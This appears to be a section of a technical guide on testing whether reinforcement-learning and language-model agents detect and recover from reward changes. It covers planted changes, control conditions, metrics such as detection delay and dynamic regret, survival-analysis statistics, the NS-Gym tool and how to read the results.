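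In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn across episodes, much as RL² does. The model plays the same game three times with the full record in its context, and its reward is the total number of successes. After training on five other games, Qwen3-8B solved 55% of mazes on its third try, compared with 22% before training and 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, matched GPT-5.2 on the two unfamiliar games in the test.

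The game never changed between a model's three tries, so training did not reward the model for discarding old evidence. As with recurrent agents, engineers could reward this by changing the game between tries during training.

Such training works only if the model sometimes switches. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a game in which a key may stop working because the lock has changed, and the agent can try a hammer instead. GRPO pushes the model towards the hammer only if at least one attempt in the group uses it and wins. If a model switches in 1% of attempts and each group has 16 attempts, about 15% of groups contain a switch. If it switches in 10% of attempts, about 81% do. A model that rarely switches may therefore need instructions or examples that make it switch before reinforcement learning can help.

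### Changing the context or the weights

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compared learning through context with continuing to train the weights. Qwen3.5-9B worked through 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of simulated apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task.

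| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning between tasks | 28.8% |
| Weight updates with GRPO | 37.0% |
| Best method of keeping past attempts in context | 49.4% |
| The same context method with GRPO | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in context gave the larger gain, and it lets an agent use a new experience on its next task without waiting for training. But on the database tasks, it also encouraged agents to submit answers without querying the database first, which they did increasingly often. Adding GRPO restored many of these queries. After a change in rewards or tools, such a query might be the agent's first chance to discover that an old method no longer works.

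None of the four environments changed during the experiment. If one had, the best context method would have been a poor choice, because it kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones when the space was full. After a change, the agent could be left with only old successes. A method that also kept failures and dropped the oldest attempts could keep up with a change, but in these environments it achieved 46.3%, about three percentage points less than the best method.

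## Testing an agent with planted reward changes

Good performance in an environment that never changes is little evidence that an agent can handle a change. Testers can get better evidence by planting changes, or altering the reward function in a simulation at a chosen time. Because they know when and why the reward changed and which action is best afterwards, they can directly measure how long the agent takes to respond and how much reward it loses.

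### Running the test

1. **Let the agent settle.** Confirm that it is choosing well before the change, because an agent that never learned to prefer A has nothing to recover. *NovelGym* (2024), a testing framework for agents that face unexpected changes, records performance before the change as well as the immediate drop, the time to adapt and the final performance.
2. **Copy it.** Save the agent with its weights, memory and history, and start every condition from the same copy, as Ye did with branching tool sessions.
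3. **Choose the change point at random.** A fixed schedule can favour a method whose windows happen to line up with it.
4. **Run the planted change and the controls.** The controls alter something other than the reward function, or nothing at all.
5. **Log everything.** Record each action, true reward, recorded reward and alarm, and the cause the agent names.

The changes should vary in four ways, one at a time. In the two-option example, the tests could be:

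| Property | Start with | Then try |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | A falls to 0.35, just below B |
| Frequency | One change in 10,000 steps | One every 100 steps |
| Visibility | The tester announces the change | B rises to 0.95 without notice |
| Recurrence | A falls and stays low | A alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 |

A fall to 0.7 is also worth including, because the agent should keep choosing A.

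How quickly an agent adapts also depends on how long it ran before the change. An agent that uses a plain average needs about 200 steps to abandon A after 100 earlier choices, but about 20,000 steps after 10,000 choices. A short test before deployment would therefore make it seem to adapt much faster than it would in use.

For the same reason, operators should repeat the test during deployment on a copy of the agent with its current memory and history. Planting changes in the live system would reduce real reward and could teach the agent something false. When operators later confirm a real change, they can score the agent's log the same way they would for a planted change.

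### Controls and correct responses

An agent that switches after every disturbance would do well on a test with only planted reward changes, so the controls check whether it also avoids switching when the reward has not changed.

| Condition | How to create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward change | A's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | Switch to B and report a reward change |
| No change | Leave everything as it was | Keep choosing A and raise no alarm |
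| More noise only | A pays 2 with probability 0.4, so its average stays at 0.8 | Keep choosing A and give each reward less weight |
| Changed dynamics only | Block half of all trips in the corridor example | Keep going to X and report a change in movement |
| Faulty reading | A still pays 0.8 on average, but the counter misses three of every four rewards | Check the counter, keep choosing A and report the fault |

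A detector that passes the no-change control can still fail the noise control. In the noise control, A fails 60% of the time instead of 20%, but its average reward is the same. The CUSUM counter with a threshold of five would raise a false alarm after about 16 steps on average.

The faulty counter and the real fall in reward produce identical records, so testers should give the agent a second measurement, such as an independent count of rewards. They should provide it in every condition so that its presence isn't a clue to which condition the agent is in. Without a second measurement, the agent should answer that it can't tell the two apart.

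An agent can choose the right action without having identified what changed. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the final images, and showed people only the later part of each sequence. Either swap reverses which starting image is better, so choosing the better image doesn't show which change a person had noticed.

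Testers should ask the agent for the cause separately and compare its answers across all conditions. With equal numbers of runs in the five conditions above, an agent that always names the reward function as the cause would be right in every reward-change run but in only 20% of runs overall.

### What to record

Measuring **detection delay** requires a rule for early alarms. If a detector raises a false alarm every 50 steps or so, one will soon follow any change by chance and can look like a quick detection. *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, counts a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports the change after it appears and has not reported one earlier.

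The measured delay also depends on when the count starts. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts from the first step at which the change is observable. If B improves, that step is the agent's first try of B after the change. Testers should record both the wait until that try and the time from the try to the alarm. A long wait means that the agent probes too rarely, and a long delay after the try means that it uses the evidence poorly.

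**Recovery time** should require performance to stay above the threshold for a minimum period, so that one lucky reward doesn't count as recovery. **False switches** are moves away from the best option when no alternative has become better. **Dynamic regret** should be calculated from the true rewards, not the recorded ones. The record should also include the **named cause**.

### How averages hide failures

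The average return over a whole run can hide a slow recovery. Suppose A falls to 0.2 halfway through a 1,000-step run, and each agent stays with B after switching to it.

| Agent | Total reward | Dynamic regret after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Switches after 10 steps | 598 | 2 |
| Switches after 100 steps | 580 | 20 |
| Tries B on 10% of steps before the change, then switches after 10 steps | 578 | 2 |

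An agent that takes ten times as long to switch earns only 3% less in total. It even earns slightly more than the agent that probed B, although probing would have been valuable if B had improved instead. Run and Ding therefore recommend reporting performance before the change, immediately after it, during recovery, and when an old reward function returns.

Averaging across runs can also hide differences between them. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur 32 times on a task in which two options swapped reward probabilities halfway through. The average curve showed a weak shift away from the option that had become worse, with wide variation between runs. Some runs never adapted, and others chose the worse option 40% to 60% of the time, possibly because they were switching at random.

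An average across runs can't distinguish an agent that sometimes gets stuck from one that ignores rewards. If half the runs switch immediately and half never do, the old option's average share of choices is 50%, just as it would be if every run chose at random. Only the individual runs show which problem the agent has.

Centaur's results also show why an agent has to make its own choices during a test. Given the record of a simple simulated learner, Centaur predicted the learner's next choice better than Llama 3.1-70B did, but Llama showed the clearer reversal when each model made its own choices. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice can be right on most steps because switches are rare.

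Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give a similar warning about ordinary learning in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. In 1,000 runs of DQN on Mountain Car, most agents had a final return near −450 and some were near −250, while the mean was about −425. They suggest tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a chosen share of individual runs, such as 90%. A confidence interval for the mean only estimates the average across runs, and it narrows as runs are added, however much the agents differ.

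Averaging only the middle half of the runs gives a steadier result, but it would leave out every failure if 5% of agents never adapted. Testers should plot each run and report the share that recovered.

### How many runs to make

Suppose an agent makes no false switches in 60 independent control runs. If its true chance of a false switch per run is p, the chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

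p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

A true rate of about 5% is therefore still plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses this formula for small medical trials with no adverse events. For more than 30 participants, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n, or 5% here.

| False switches | Control runs | Upper limit on the true rate |
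|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 60 | 7.7% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |

The false-switch rate applies to runs of the tested length. If each control run lasted 1,000 steps and the true rate were 4.9%, a deployment of 10,000 steps would have about a 39% chance of at least one false switch, assuming the risk stayed constant.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that never adapt. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on the PuddleWorld task did very badly. At that rate, ten runs would include no such failure about 60% of the time, and testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

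Close agreement among a few runs is weak evidence that those runs are enough. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports two tasks whose confidence intervals were wider after 20 runs than after three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

### Runs that had not recovered

When a test ends before an agent recovers, its recovery time is unknown but longer than the time observed. Leaving such runs out makes the agent look faster, and recording the cutoff as the recovery time also understates the delay. The Kaplan–Meier method uses the partial information instead. As *Too much information* (2022) explains for computer programs stopped before they finish, it estimates the share still unfinished at time t as

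S(t) = product, over event times up to t, of (1 − d/n)

In a recovery test, d is the number of runs that recover at each event time, and n is the number still under observation just before that time.

Suppose six of ten runs recover after 10, 20, 20, 30, 50 and 80 steps. The next planted change cuts one run short at step 40, before it recovers, and the other three haven't recovered when the test ends at step 100.

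| Step | Still under observation | Recover | Estimated share not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 36% |

The six successful runs took 35 steps on average to recover. The area under the full curve gives a mean of about 60 steps before recovery or the 100-step limit, whichever comes first. A good report would include this restricted mean, the median of 50 steps, and the 36% not recovered by step 100. The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its progress, so testers shouldn't stop a run early because it looks hopeless.

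*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) uses this method for robots that move objects between bins. It treats the finishing time as unknown if a robot runs out of time, but as infinite if a robot loses an object outside its workspace, because the robot can't recover. In a reward test, an infinite time would suit an agent that has permanently disabled the better option, but a slow agent should count as unfinished.

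Testers should also publish the curve, since different summaries can rank agents differently. In Arkhangelskiy's comparison of four robot policies, one called ACT came third on a score based on the restricted mean but first on the chance of finishing sooner than a human operator in a random pairing.

### Baselines for agents that adapt through context

An agent could recover slowly because it fails to detect the change, keeps relying on old evidence or cannot determine what to do next. To distinguish these causes, Run and Ding propose comparing the agent with copies that have the same fixed weights but different histories.

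| Baseline | History the model receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No context | None | How much performance comes from training alone |
| Recent only | The latest steps | Whether longer memory helps or hurts |
| Full history | Everything | Whether selecting evidence helps |
| Known change point | Only evidence since the true change | The value of knowing when to forget |
| Stale-context adversary | Current evidence plus convincing old evidence | How far outdated evidence can mislead the agent |
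| Random or similarity-only retrieval | Memories chosen at random or by resemblance | Whether the agent's own way of selecting memories adds anything |

If the version with the known change point recovers quickly and the ordinary agent doesn't, the ordinary agent is having trouble detecting the change or choosing which evidence to use. If both are slow, the agent may be exploring too little or using new evidence badly. When an old reward function returns, the version with the known change point should also use evidence from the earlier period when that function applied. For agents that update their weights, a learner restarted at the true change point serves as a similar baseline.

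The comparison with stale evidence has to be closely matched. Suppose both versions receive the same 10 results from after A's reward fell. One also receives 50 earlier successes with A, and the other receives neutral text of the same length. If the first chooses B 40% of the time and the second chooses it 90% of the time, the old evidence reduces reward by 0.1 per step. Run and Ding recommend using old evidence that was strong when it was valid, because weak evidence is too easy to ignore.

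### NS-Gym

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made software for planting changes in environments from Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks. A scheduler controls when a change occurs, which can be at every step, periodically, at random or at times the tester specifies. A separate update function controls how a parameter changes, for example by a fixed amount or a random walk.

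NS-Gym can leave the agent uninformed, notify it that a parameter has changed, or also tell it by how much. It can also give a planning agent an up-to-date model that leaves out future changes. In one test, a pole balanced on a cart grew heavier at every step. A planner that simulates possible actions kept the pole up for an average of 703 steps with notifications and 149 without. On a slippery grid, notifications did not improve the same planner's score, which was 0.15 with them and 0.24 without.

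The current version, NS-Gym 1.1.0 from November 2026, supports simple control tasks, simulated robots and grids. Keplinger and colleagues list its adjustable parameters, such as gravity, mass, friction and the chance of slipping. These built-in parameters all affect the dynamics rather than the reward function, so they suit the dynamics control better than the main test.

Testers can add reward changes with a wrapper, a piece of code that sits between the environment and the agent. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* describes one that applies any chosen function to each reward. That function receives only the reward, so it can halve every reward but can't lower A's alone when A and B both give a reward of 1. Testers need a wrapper that also uses the action if they want to change A's reward alone. A wrapper can also create the faulty-reading control, as long as testers keep the original reward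 for scoring.

NS-Gym also estimates how difficult a change is by comparing the returns of several existing policies before and after it. This estimate can be misleading when rewards change, because a policy that always chooses option A earns the same return after option B improves. Dynamic regret is a better measure if testers know the best policy after the change.

### Reading the results

| Pattern in the results | Likely fault | Next check |
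|---|---|---|
| False switches when nothing changes | Threshold too low, or correlated rewards | Look for clusters of failures, then raise the threshold |
| False switches only when noise rises | The agent mistakes noise for a change | Vary the noise while keeping the average fixed |
| Reacts when A falls but not when B rises | Too little probing | Count how often the agent tries B after the rise |
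| Tries B often after it improves but doesn't switch | Old estimates outweigh new rewards | Shorten the history from before the change |
| Prompt alarm, slow recovery | Slow updating or outdated stored data | Compare with a restart at the true change point |
| Fast with a known change point, slow without one | Poor detection or selection of evidence | Measure the time from first evidence to alarm |
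| Recovers the first time but slowly when an old reward returns | Too much forgetting, or failure to recognise the old mode | Supply the evidence from the mode's earlier appearance |
| Right action, wrong cause | The same action suits several causes | Use conditions with different best actions |
| Leaves A when only the reading is faulty | The agent trusts the recorded reward | See whether it uses a second measurement |
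| Average curve shifts only partway | Some runs never adapt, or many choose at random | Plot every run separately |
| High average return, long recovery time | Long stable periods hide the loss | Recalculate regret from the change point onward |
| Short average recovery time, many unfinished runs | The average leaves out the slowest runs | Plot the Kaplan–Meier curve and extend the test |
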